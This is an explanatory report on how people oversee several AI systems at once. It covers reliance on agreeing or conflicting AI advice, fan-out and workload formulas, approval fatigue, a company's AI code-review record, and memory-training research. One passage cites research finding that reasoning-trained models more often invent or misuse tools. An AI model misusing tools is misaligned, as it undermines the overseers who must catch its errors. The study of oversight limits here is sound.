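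The agreement in this experiment did not indicate accuracy, but participants could not have known that because they received no feedback. The experiment therefore shows that people rely on agreement by default, which is often sensible because agreement between AI systems is usually somewhat informative outside the laboratory. The results for wrong verdicts are also based on few cars, since only eight listings of each kind had a wrong verdict. The researchers didn't record whether people looked at the partial verdicts, so some participants may have missed the conflict.

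Participants' average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in the four versions of the experiment, well below the AI's 75%. Overall, they rejected about two correct AI verdicts for every wrong one. Anything that made them follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their scores, even an interface that taught them nothing about the cars. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in trust could have lowered their scores.

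### Why disagreement seems to matter in some studies

Mishra and colleagues' results seem to contradict the studies in which disagreement made people more cautious, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Tsuchiya and Baba compared cases where the advisers agreed with cases where they didn't. The same comparison among people who saw the partial verdicts on cars shows the same pattern. They followed 80% of correct overall verdicts when the parts agreed and 69% when the parts conflicted, and they rejected 25% of wrong verdicts when the parts agreed and 47% when they conflicted. Only a comparison with the group that saw no partial verdicts shows that agreement had raised people's trust and conflict had left it unchanged.

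That group also suggests that some cases make people more sceptical by themselves. It saw no partial verdicts, yet it rejected 46% of wrong overall verdicts on listings where the parts conflicted and 38% where they agreed. The difference is uncertain, but the photographs and specifications may have given people reasons for doubt. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign disagreements to cases at random either. Their advisers may have disagreed on profiles that gave mixed signals, so some of the effect that Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to dissent may come from the profiles.

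Lu and colleagues compared people who saw a second opinion with people who saw none, and found that disagreement reduced reliance. When two advisers disagree about a film review, the reader has to break the tie. In the car experiment, the overall verdict always agreed with one of the two partial verdicts. The system had already used both kinds of evidence to reach that verdict, so participants could reasonably have assumed that it had dealt with the conflict.

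The form of the conflict may also matter. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, who relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. An inconsistent explanation gives readers something specific to check, but readers have to work out which source is wrong when a label tells them that the photographs suggest a fair price and the specifications do not. Mishra and colleagues tested explanations, but each supported one verdict, and none addressed the conflict between them.

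This suggests that three reasons from each system may not help the manager decide between 0.80 and 0.20. She could instead ask why one system predicts that the warehouse stock will arrive and another doesn't, and then check the fact on which they differ. None of these experiments tested that approach.

### When agreement is a good guide

People made much better use of two AI answers in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round, a team picked two AI systems from a pool of 16. On the questions relevant here, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw each system's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and discussed what to submit. The tournaments produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI answer.

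| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams relied mostly on agreement between the AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one system was right. One researcher watched recordings of the games to see why teams revised their answers, and attributed 55% of decisions to agreement between the systems, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 2% to the confidence scores. Players were wise to ignore those scores, which were little better than chance at identifying the right answer when players and AI disagreed.

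Agreement between AI systems is a better guide on open quiz questions than on yes-or-no questions, because an open question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time and err independently. On a yes-or-no question, they are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. They agree in both cases, so a shared answer is right 69% of the time. If each system, when wrong, picks at random from ten wrong answers, they share a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, and a shared answer is right 96% of the time. Systems with similar training will share more wrong answers than this, but agreement is still a better guide on open questions.

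Agreement could still mislead the teams. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time. They did worse when one system repeated their own mistake and the other was right, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say it affected skilled teams most. But two matching answers against one also look like good evidence to players who can't tell that a system has repeated their mistake.

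Sometimes a team settled such a conflict by reading the explanations. In one game, one of the systems agreed with the players and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players trusted the second system's explanation more because it cited the wording of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was correct.

However, players didn't always rely on the right features. The researchers tested 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that players would choose it. Sound understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model, were among the best signs of a correct answer. Players were drawn more to explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question in wording. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of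 both correctness and players' choices.

The tournaments were very different from the online experiments. The players were experts who wanted to win and could discuss each answer with their teammates. The question writers had tried to make the questions hard for humans and AI in different ways, which gave each side more to contribute. A pair of AI answers was therefore more likely to fill a gap in the players' knowledge than in the online experiments, where the advice was a decision tree's prediction from seven facts the participants had just read.

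### Learning which system to trust

The quiz teams also appeared to get better at handling disagreement. When the two systems gave different answers and one was right, teams picked the right one in 27% of cases early in the tournament and 75% later. Sessions lasted about two hours. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that people can learn to judge conflicting AI output, but Gor and colleagues did not set out to test training, and several other things changed between rounds.

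Each game had its own theme, so later questions may have suited the players or the AI systems better. Teams could also replace their AI systems before each round, and the knockout games at the end eliminated weaker teams before the last rounds. Any of these changes, as well as learning by the players, could raise the average. A better test would give the same people comparable conflicts before and after practice, and compare them with people who had not practised.

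The players did learn something about the systems. They started with only nicknames, such as RodeRunner and Magicarp, and saw during play which systems answered correctly. In the in-person tournament, the order in which teams valued the systems correlated at 0.76 with the points those systems earned. In the online tournament, the correlation was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight systems.

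In another part of the game, teams could also silence a system that kept answering too early. Eight of the nine teams earned more points this way than they would have by leaving their systems on. But only 9% of the decisions to silence a system came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, after the system might already have lost the team points.

People had much less chance to learn in the other experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba revealed the right answers only for three practice cases, and participants in the car experiment received no feedback on their decisions. These studies show how people treat advice from AI systems they don't know.

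### The largest panels and longest answers

These experiments measured accuracy with at most five advisers. The task was a yes-or-no question, and each explanation drew on three facts. None of the experiments gave people nine outputs, so they cannot show whether accuracy would begin to fall at that number. Nor did any give people five long reports that cited different evidence, which would be closer to what the manager has to read.

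In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people saw more outputs at once. In one condition, they saw ten answers from the same language model to the same prompt. Five participants used the system to find out who invented the light bulb. Some compared the answers and took consistency as a sign that the model was accurate. One said the ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation," and another would have trusted the system less if the outputs had often disagreed. These comments show how people use a large set of answers, but not how often they would have reached the right one.

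Ten answers from one model are likely to repeat the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between ten different models. Disagreement among one model's answers is still a useful warning of uncertainty.

With longer answers, people must also judge quality. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared two written responses to the same question and didn't always place more trust in the objectively better one. Showing sources increased trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources on subjective ones. If people can misjudge a single pair of answers, the number of answers a person can read doesn't show how many she can judge. A test of larger panels would need to measure both, for instance by checking whether participants noticed a decisive fact that appeared in only one output.

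## Workload and fatigue when one person oversees many AI systems

So far the manager has had one order to judge. Suppose she now runs several AI systems at once, each handling orders from different suppliers. Each system works alone for a while, then stops with a result or a question, and she has to respond before the system can usefully continue. Even if each decision is easy, she can run out of time or attention because the decisions keep coming.

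### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have studied the similar problem of how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they call *fan-out*. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend restoring its performance.

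fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each of the manager's systems runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of her attention, she can attend to four others while the first one runs, so fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. If she has to resolve a conflict each time and needs ten minutes, she can attend to only two others, and fan-out drops to 3.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, express the same idea as a share of the person's time. A system that takes five minutes out of every 25 uses 20% of her attention, so the fan-out is again 1/0.20 = 5. They also warn that a longer neglect time doesn't always help. A robot that understood instructions written in formal logic might work alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than the operator saved. Similarly, an AI system that works for two hours and then returns a report that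 takes half an hour to check still has a fan-out of 120/30 + 1 = 5.

Neglect time also depends on the manager's standards. If she wants to catch a mistaken order within 10 minutes instead of 20, her fan-out falls from 5 to 3. Distrust can also lower fan-out, because people who don't trust a robot step in sooner.

When the systems differ, Crandall and colleagues check whether each one can run unattended long enough for the person to deal with the rest. One system that needs frequent attention can therefore make the whole team unmanageable. If it can run unattended for only four minutes and the others need five minutes of attention each, it will need help before the person has finished with one of them.

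### What the formula leaves out

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound on how many independent robots one person can manage. Robots are independent if none can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. AI systems that answer the same question are not independent in this sense. When one contradicts another, the manager has to look at both.

Switching between systems also takes time. If she needs two minutes to remember where she left off with each system, its interaction time is seven minutes and fan-out is 3.9, so she can manage only three systems fully. She may also have to return early, because a robot's performance can keep falling while its operator catches up. *FleetScape* (2026), a planned study of drone pilots, allowed five seconds to grasp a drone's situation, on top of 33 seconds of manual control. Returning to a half-read invoice dispute would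 probably take longer than five seconds.

The formula counts even a five-second wait as neglect time, though a person can do little with it. In CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, Jack Downey, a consultant who builds automation systems with AI, describes tasks that take five seconds, 50 seconds and five minutes.

Irregular timing is a further problem because several systems may need the manager at once. In the table, her systems are assumed to run for an average of 20 minutes and need an average of five minutes of attention, with both times varying at random (following exponential distributions).

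| Systems | Share of her time that is free | Average wait for her attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 31% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 20% | 6.2 minutes |

By the formula, she can just manage five systems. With that many, she is free a fifth of the time, yet each system waits more than six minutes for her on average, because she can't use her free time in quiet periods to do the work that arrives in busy ones.

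*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot in training needed help with four manipulation tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. It cautions that these averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. At the upper figure, each robot needs help about 3% of the time. If the robots' needs are unrelated, there is still about a one in four chance that when one calls for help, another already needs it.

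Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) write in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula also ignores false alarms. For the manager, a false alarm might occur when two systems appear to disagree about a delivery date only because one counts working days. She has to read both answers to find that out.

Olsen and Goodrich add that working memory is another limit. An operator with more robots has more states and abilities to keep track of, so each robot takes more effort to deal with. An interaction time measured with one system therefore underestimates the time each system needs when the operator oversees five.

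### Experiments with several robots

In a simulated search and rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once, as 2.30 for robots that could make their own plans and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. These figures imply that each robot took about 43% of the operator's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't, so she could manage two robots at most.

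Researchers can also find the limit directly, by adding robots until the results stop improving. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found this plateau at about eight simulated robots in a search task. Olsen and Wood suspected that the number depended heavily on the task, and the crowdsourcing study found some tasks with no plateau. A plateau doesn't always mark the operator's limit. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a search with only two targets never needs more than two robots, even if the operator can control ten well.

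Supervising more robots at once can save a lot of time but lower the quality of the work. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested this with a person guiding robots that had to move objects in cluttered scenes without grasping them. It compared 40 runs in which the operator guided one robot with ten runs in which the operator guided four at once. With a limit of five minutes per run, 20 scenes would take up to 100 minutes one at a time but at most 25 minutes in groups of four. The robots guided in parallel took slightly longer to plan, succeeded less often, and spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the operator.

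These experiments measured how well robots completed physical tasks, which differs considerably from judging conflicting answers. An operator can see when a robot is stuck in front of a tree, but an AI system that has misread a contract may keep producing fluent work, so its manager can't see that its neglect time has run out. She has to either check the work on a schedule or use a second system to detect errors, and then decide which system is right when they disagree.

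### Attention over a long session

Fan-out doesn't account for changes in a person's performance over the day. Laboratory experiments since the 1940s have found that people who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as a session goes on. Overseeing AI systems can be a similar task when the systems are usually right. If a manager reviews 100 actions in a day and two are mistakes, she could get 98% of her decisions right by approving them all unread, so her overall accuracy would barely show whether she was still paying attention.

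Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. They connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation. Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. If that is right, longer neglect times partly defeat their purpose, because a manager who leaves a system running alone for an afternoon returns knowing little about how it reached its answer.

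Such gaps in understanding can build up over weeks. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) relates an example from the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey, whose students built software products in teams. Eight weeks into the course, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students first blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey calls this "cognitive debt". This is only one team's experience, but a manager who approves orders without following the reasons could likewise find, a month later, that she no longer knows why she uses a particular supplier.

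### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known figures on fatigue from AI come from a survey by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which polled 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January 2026. Julie Bedard and five co-authors reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in March, and BCG summarises their article in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026).

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the respondents who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. They reported only whether this had ever happened, not how often. To answer yes, they also had to judge that excessive AI use had caused their fatigue, and they may have been wrong about that.

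The survey also asked people how many AI tools they used at once and how much they agreed that AI had made them more productive. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| AI tools used at the same time | Agreement that AI increased productivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 or more | 3.7 |

In the survey described in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), self-reported productivity gains shrank after three tools. People with four or more tools still reported larger gains than people with one, and their average answer was on the positive side of the scale. Rogelberg's claim that self-reported productivity "plummeted" with four or more tools is therefore too strong, and the survey doesn't show that anyone produced less.

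The peak at three resembles the plateau that Tsuchiya and Baba found after three advisers, probably by coincidence. Their advisers all answered the same question, while a worker's three tools might be a search engine, a coding assistant and an image generator, which never contradict each other. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people's answers were correct.

Oversight seems to be a large part of the strain. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Isarta quotes an engineering manager who kept switching between a tool that advised on technical decisions and another that wrote drafts, "double-checking everything", until managing the tools became harder than solving the problem.

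Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* says that respondents with brain fry also reported making more mistakes, both minor and serious. But nobody checked their work, and people who feel exhausted may remember more of their errors or judge themselves more harshly. The survey also compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that using more tools caused the fatigue. People who use four tools may have more demanding jobs than people who use one, and might be just as tired without AI. The survey also didn't measure whether people judged AI output less accurately.

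Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, a co-author, told reporters that the fatigue goes away when people take a break. If so, fatigue may limit the number of systems the manager can oversee less than it limits how long she can work without a break. Employees also reported less fatigue when their managers made time to answer questions about AI. Answering questions may reduce fatigue, or managers who have time for questions may run calmer teams.

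### Code review under rising volume

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of them.

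The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
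| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before because there were more reviewers, but the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, but the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

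He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to undo more changes, as they should have if thinner review had let through many more faulty ones. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the company's code than to add a new feature there. AI-written changes were merged as often as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, which doesn't suggest that people were approving them with little scrutiny.

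This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a slower decline. A faulty change is reversed only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the change. He and his colleagues say that their measures miss service failures, undiscovered defects and code that is getting harder to maintain. The company may also have labeled safer changes as AI-written more often than riskier ones.

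The company kept up partly by giving people less to review, so its record can't show how accurately a person would judge twice as many changes if she had to read them all. Code review also differs from the manager's task. A reviewer usually decides whether one change is acceptable and can run tests on it, whereas the manager has to choose between answers and may not learn for weeks which one was right.

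### Will people adapt?

One objection to designing AI systems around today's fatigue is that the fatigue is temporary. People learned to use search engines and autocomplete without trusting them blindly, and they may learn to oversee AI agents too. Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

One objection to comparing AI agents with search engines is that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan in many steps and needs a person to authorise its actions along the way. That person has to keep track of much more. This is a good reason to expect slower learning, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Air traffic controllers also follow many aircraft at once, after long training.

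Their second reply is that people increasingly report difficulty paying attention, and that brain recordings show reduced connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Neither finding is much evidence about whether people will adapt. We would expect such reports in the first years of a technology whether or not people later adjust, and writing an essay with AI isn't the same as supervising it.

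The third reply is that the systems change too fast for people to adjust. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones. An overseer who had learned to catch earlier models' mistakes would then face different ones. This is probably their best argument, though more capable systems may make fewer mistakes overall and need less attention, which would raise fan-out.

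Some evidence from the software company supports each side. Its developers clearly learned to produce more with AI. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using it and had about doubled after nine months of use. Reviewers showed no comparable gain, and the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. They may have learned which changes they could safely approve without comment, or they may have been looking less closely. The rate of reversals stayed flat, which fits the first explanation but would also fit the second if the faults had not yet been found.

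A company could tell these apart by planting known errors in AI output and counting how many a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method for monitoring oversight. Suppose the manager catches 90% of planted errors in the first hour of the day and 80% in the last. The company would need about 100 planted errors for each of those hours before the difference reached two standard errors. At one planted error an hour, the test would take 100 working days. Planting them more often would be quicker, but errors would no longer be rare, and she might stay alert only because she kept finding them. Repeating the test with more systems would show where her accuracy starts to fall, and repeating it a year later would show whether she had adapted.

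## Whether memory training increases capacity

If a manager can judge more outputs after a year of practice, her working memory may have grown, or she may only be using it better. One experiment seems to show that practice can greatly enlarge working memory. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, report that one person raised his digit span, the number of digits he could repeat in order after hearing them once, from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice.

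### From 7 digits to 79

The trainee was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate as the researchers could have hoped to find. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if he repeated the list correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. Faloon also described what he had been thinking.

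*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes how Faloon improved. On the first day he repeated the digits to himself and remembered seven. By the fourth day he had reached eight or nine and said he could go no further. On the fifth day his span rose above ten, because he had started hearing the digits as running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, and to him 3492 was 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added dates and ages, so that 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. After six months he was coding 95% of the digits in these ways.

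The researchers tested whether his memory span depended on his knowledge of running. His span was then about 16 digits. It fell by about 20% when they chose digits that he couldn't interpret as running times, and rose by more than 25% when every group of digits could be a running time.

Memorizing digits as running times can't explain all of Faloon's improvement. Someone who can hold seven four-digit running times should stop at 28 digits. Faloon stalled at about 18, when he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he got past this point by arranging the groups in a hierarchy. He planned for two groups of four digits, then two groups of three, and repeated the last few digits to himself. When these clusters grew beyond four groups each, he stalled again, and he recovered by adding another level.

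Chase and Ericsson call such a plan a *retrieval structure*, a learned set of places to store items and look for them later. Faloon's response times suggest that he searched by cluster. When the researchers gave him one group and asked for the group before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds if both groups belonged to the same cluster and 10.1 seconds if they didn't.

Another trainee stopped improving because she had no retrieval structure. She turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on September 3, 1965. At first she improved about as fast as Faloon, but she tried to keep all the dates in mind at once. She never got beyond four of them, or about 18 digits, and quit after about 100 hours.

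### Did his capacity grow?

Chase and Ericsson concluded that practice had not increased Faloon's memory capacity. After he had practiced for three months, they switched him from digits to letters, and his span dropped to about six consonants. The size of his groups didn't grow either, as it presumably could have with a larger capacity. The running times he used to group digits almost always had three or four digits, and he came to put no more than four groups in a cluster.

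Faloon also recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it. He lost only the last group of digits, which he had been rehearsing, so the rest must have been in long-term memory. His recall after a session supports this too. Most people can recall almost nothing from an hour of digit lists, but Faloon once spent about an hour recalling a session's lists and recovered every group except one.

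One weakness of the evidence from letters is that the researchers gave him little practice with them. He also once used his retrieval structure to recall a list of 14 names, so parts of the skill may have worked for more than digits. That would make his method more general, but it wouldn't mean his working memory had grown.

### Skilled memory theory

From these results, Chase and Ericsson developed *skilled memory theory*, which explains exceptional memory by three things people acquire: enough knowledge of the material to give it meaning, a retrieval structure they can use to locate it, and, through practice, greater speed in storing and finding it. They can then use long-term memory for tasks that would otherwise require working memory. In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) write that people can acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". Jiang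 and colleagues would call this a gain in efficiency.

If the theory is right, researchers should be able to build such a memory on purpose. Chase and Ericsson taught Faloon's system to a second runner, who reached 68 digits. In *Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory*, Kliegl, Smith and colleagues (1987) supplied the knowledge themselves. They trained two students in the method of loci, in which a person pictures each item at a place along a familiar route, in this case a series of Berlin landmarks.

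One student learned the dates of 100 historical events. When 492 appeared on the screen, he read it as 1492, thought of Columbus, and pictured him at the next landmark. The first time he tried the whole method, at his own pace, he recalled 72 of 75 digits. Before the training, the other student had attempted 300 ordinary digit lists without improving. He then learned a noun for every pair of digits, such as "coffee" for 78.

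| Trainee | Code for the digits | Longest list | Where the skill ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faloon | Running times, ages, years | 82 digits, one second each | About six consonants |
| Second runner | Running times, ages, years | 68 digits, one second each | No gain in letter span |
| Trainee without a retrieval structure | Dates and times of day | About 18 digits, one second each | Four groups |
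| Student who learned dates | Historical events | 90 digits, one second each | Ten digits on an ordinary test |
| Student who learned nouns | Concrete nouns | 80 digits, five seconds each | Lists at two seconds per digit |

The 90-digit result is less impressive than it looks because, at that speed, Kliegl and colleagues built the lists from only 25 of the dates the student had learned. Choosing 30 times among 25 dates gives about as many possible lists as 42 random digits would. On an ordinary digit-span test, he improved from 7 to 10. The student who learned nouns could code any digits, but he needed time. At two seconds per digit, he averaged about six correct pairs out of 40.

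Both students learned the code and the route quickly and needed long practice only to become fast. The method of loci also helped with other material. Before training, the student who learned dates recalled two or three of 30 words in the right positions. Afterwards he recalled all 30, at four seconds per word. A manager could probably learn to memorise 15 reasons this way, but she wouldn't need to, because they are already on her screen.

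### Computerised training

Faloon was free to invent memory tricks. Designers of computerised working-memory training want to prevent such tricks because they hope to increase capacity itself. In a typical exercise, *n-back*, people compare each new item with an earlier one. In another, *complex span*, they memorise a series of items and do a distracting task between them. The program makes the exercise harder as the person improves.

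People get better at the exercises they practise, so researchers test whether the improvement transfers to other tasks. Improvement on similar tasks, such as another memory test, is called *near transfer*, and improvement on dissimilar tasks, such as reasoning problems, is called *far transfer*. If training increased general memory capacity, it should produce both.

Researchers have run so many trials of memory training that they now combine the meta-analyses themselves in second-order meta-analyses. Sala and colleagues (2019) did this for several age groups in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. According to the summary in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer…* (Fransen, 2024), an article on whether such training helps athletes, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks in healthy adults and especially in typically developing children, but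 less clearly in children with learning difficulties. Sala and colleagues found no evidence that it improved reasoning, language, processing speed or cognitive control.

*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials. Trained people scored 0.335 standard deviations higher on working memory than control groups (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.447), so the average trained person would outscore about 63% of untrained people. If people can hold two to six chunks, as Cowan estimated, the standard deviation is probably about one chunk. If the whole gain came from greater capacity, training would add about a third of a chunk.

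Syed and colleagues say that the benefit in everyday life may be minimal. Their average covers mindfulness, exercise and video games as well as memory exercises. They had expected memory exercises to work best but found no significant difference between the types of training. With only six meta-analyses, they could easily have missed a real difference.

People who train may try harder on the final test because they expect to do well, so a gain over a control group that did nothing may not reflect greater capacity. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* (Vartanian, Replete and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which the control group also trained for 20 sessions, but on searching for items in a display. People who practised complex span got better at other span tests, even ones with new items and new distractions. No group improved in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve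 unfamiliar problems.

Vartanian and colleagues warn that even the better span scores don't prove a larger capacity. Some of the tests used the same letters and positions as the training, so people may have learned ways of remembering those. Stress, fatigue and sleep also affect scores. The more recent trial by Rennie and Astle didn't settle the question either.

### The case for training

Defenders can argue that near transfer is enough, because if people rely on working memory all day, a small improvement could matter even if their intelligence stays the same. Syed and colleagues cite studies in which mood and attention in daily life improved after training. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* is somewhat more favourable than the reviews of younger adults. It found small, lasting gains on working-memory tasks and a very small effect on reasoning that was only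 marginally significant.

A more specific argument is that researchers have tested transfer to the wrong tasks. Vartanian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised updating a list of letters in memory for five weeks. They improved on n-back, which also requires updating, but not on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word. All three tasks engaged the same broad brain network, but only the letter task and n-back depended on updating.

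*Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, found that children's gains on memory tasks were proportional to how closely the test resembled the training. Practice at updating a list of letters could help a manager who has to revise her opinion with every output she reads, but the two tasks have little in common beyond the updating. To revise a forecast, she may have to weigh a strike vote against a full warehouse.

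Average results might also hide benefits that occur only for some people or with some programs. The review of older adults found that gains depended on the type of exercise and the hours of training, but *Cognitive Training* warns that such differences between studies can come from sampling error alone. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, examined 50 studies of that commercial program and found consistently near-zero far transfer.

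Small trials can make far transfer look real. In one that Fransen discusses, nine footballers trained with a program called Neurotracker, and their coaches rated their passing as more accurate than that of seven controls. Their dribbling and shooting didn't improve. With groups of nine and seven, a difference must reach about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were as large as the average memory gain in Syed and colleagues' analysis, any significant result would be at least three times the true benefit.

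Brain scans haven't shown conclusively what memory training changes. Vartanian and colleagues combined scanning studies and found that training was associated with less activity in the regions that support working memory. Some researchers interpret this as greater efficiency, but activity could also fall because people have started doing the task differently, as Faloon did on his fifth day.

### What experts remember

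People also train their memories unintentionally by working in one field for years. Fingerprint examiners, for example, compare prints from crime scenes with those of possible suspects. In *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, Corbett, Tangen and colleagues (2024) tested 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age and education. Each participant studied a print for 30 seconds. Half a second after it disappeared, they began searching ten others for one from the same finger. Examiners were right 76% of the time and novices 41%, while guessing would give 10%.

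In a second experiment, the study time was only ten seconds, and some prints were more distinctive than others. Examiners and novices both did better on distinctive prints, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

Memory may not explain the whole gap. The matching print was a new impression of the same finger, so a novice could remember the original well and still not recognise the match. The comparison also does not show that the job improved anyone's memory, since people who are good with visual detail may be more likely to become examiners. Examiners with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer. Corbett and colleagues suggest that skill may level off early in a career, or that years on the job are a poor measure of it.

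Corbett and colleagues tested memory only for fingerprints, so their results can't show whether examiners remember other things better. Research on chess gives a clearer answer. Chase and Ericsson report that masters could recall a position almost perfectly after viewing it for five to ten seconds, while novices recalled three or four pieces. In a 1973 experiment by Chase and Herbert Simon, players of every level did poorly when the pieces were placed randomly. Similarly, in a 1976 study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled one.

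What experts remember also depends on what they think they are looking at. Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people both go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones. In go, players try to surround the opponent's stones, and in gomoku they try to place five in a row. The researchers showed them one position twice, rotating it and swapping the colours the second time so that nobody noticed. When people thought the position came from go, they recalled almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in go as of those that mattered in gomoku. The advantage reversed when they thought it came from gomoku.

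Most adults are experts in at least one relevant field, their own language. Ericsson and Karat found that people could repeat sentences of about 14 words, but only six or seven words in scrambled order. When repeating sentences, people sometimes left out adjectives and adverbs, but their mistakes rarely changed the meaning.

### When every panel is different

None of these experiments asked people to judge conflicting answers, so applying them to AI panels is an inference. A manager's questions about deliveries keep involving the same concerns, such as stock, trucks, ports and payments. After some years she should remember reasons involving these concerns better and see more quickly how the reasons fit together. In research that Chase and Ericsson cite, people who knew a lot about baseball recalled single sentences about a game no better than people who knew little. But they recalled sequences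 of events better, apparently because they could connect the events to the aims of the game.

She shouldn't expect the same benefit if she asks the five systems about a medical treatment. Someone who uses AI for many unrelated questions has less chance to build this kind of knowledge, and memory exercises are unlikely to replace it.

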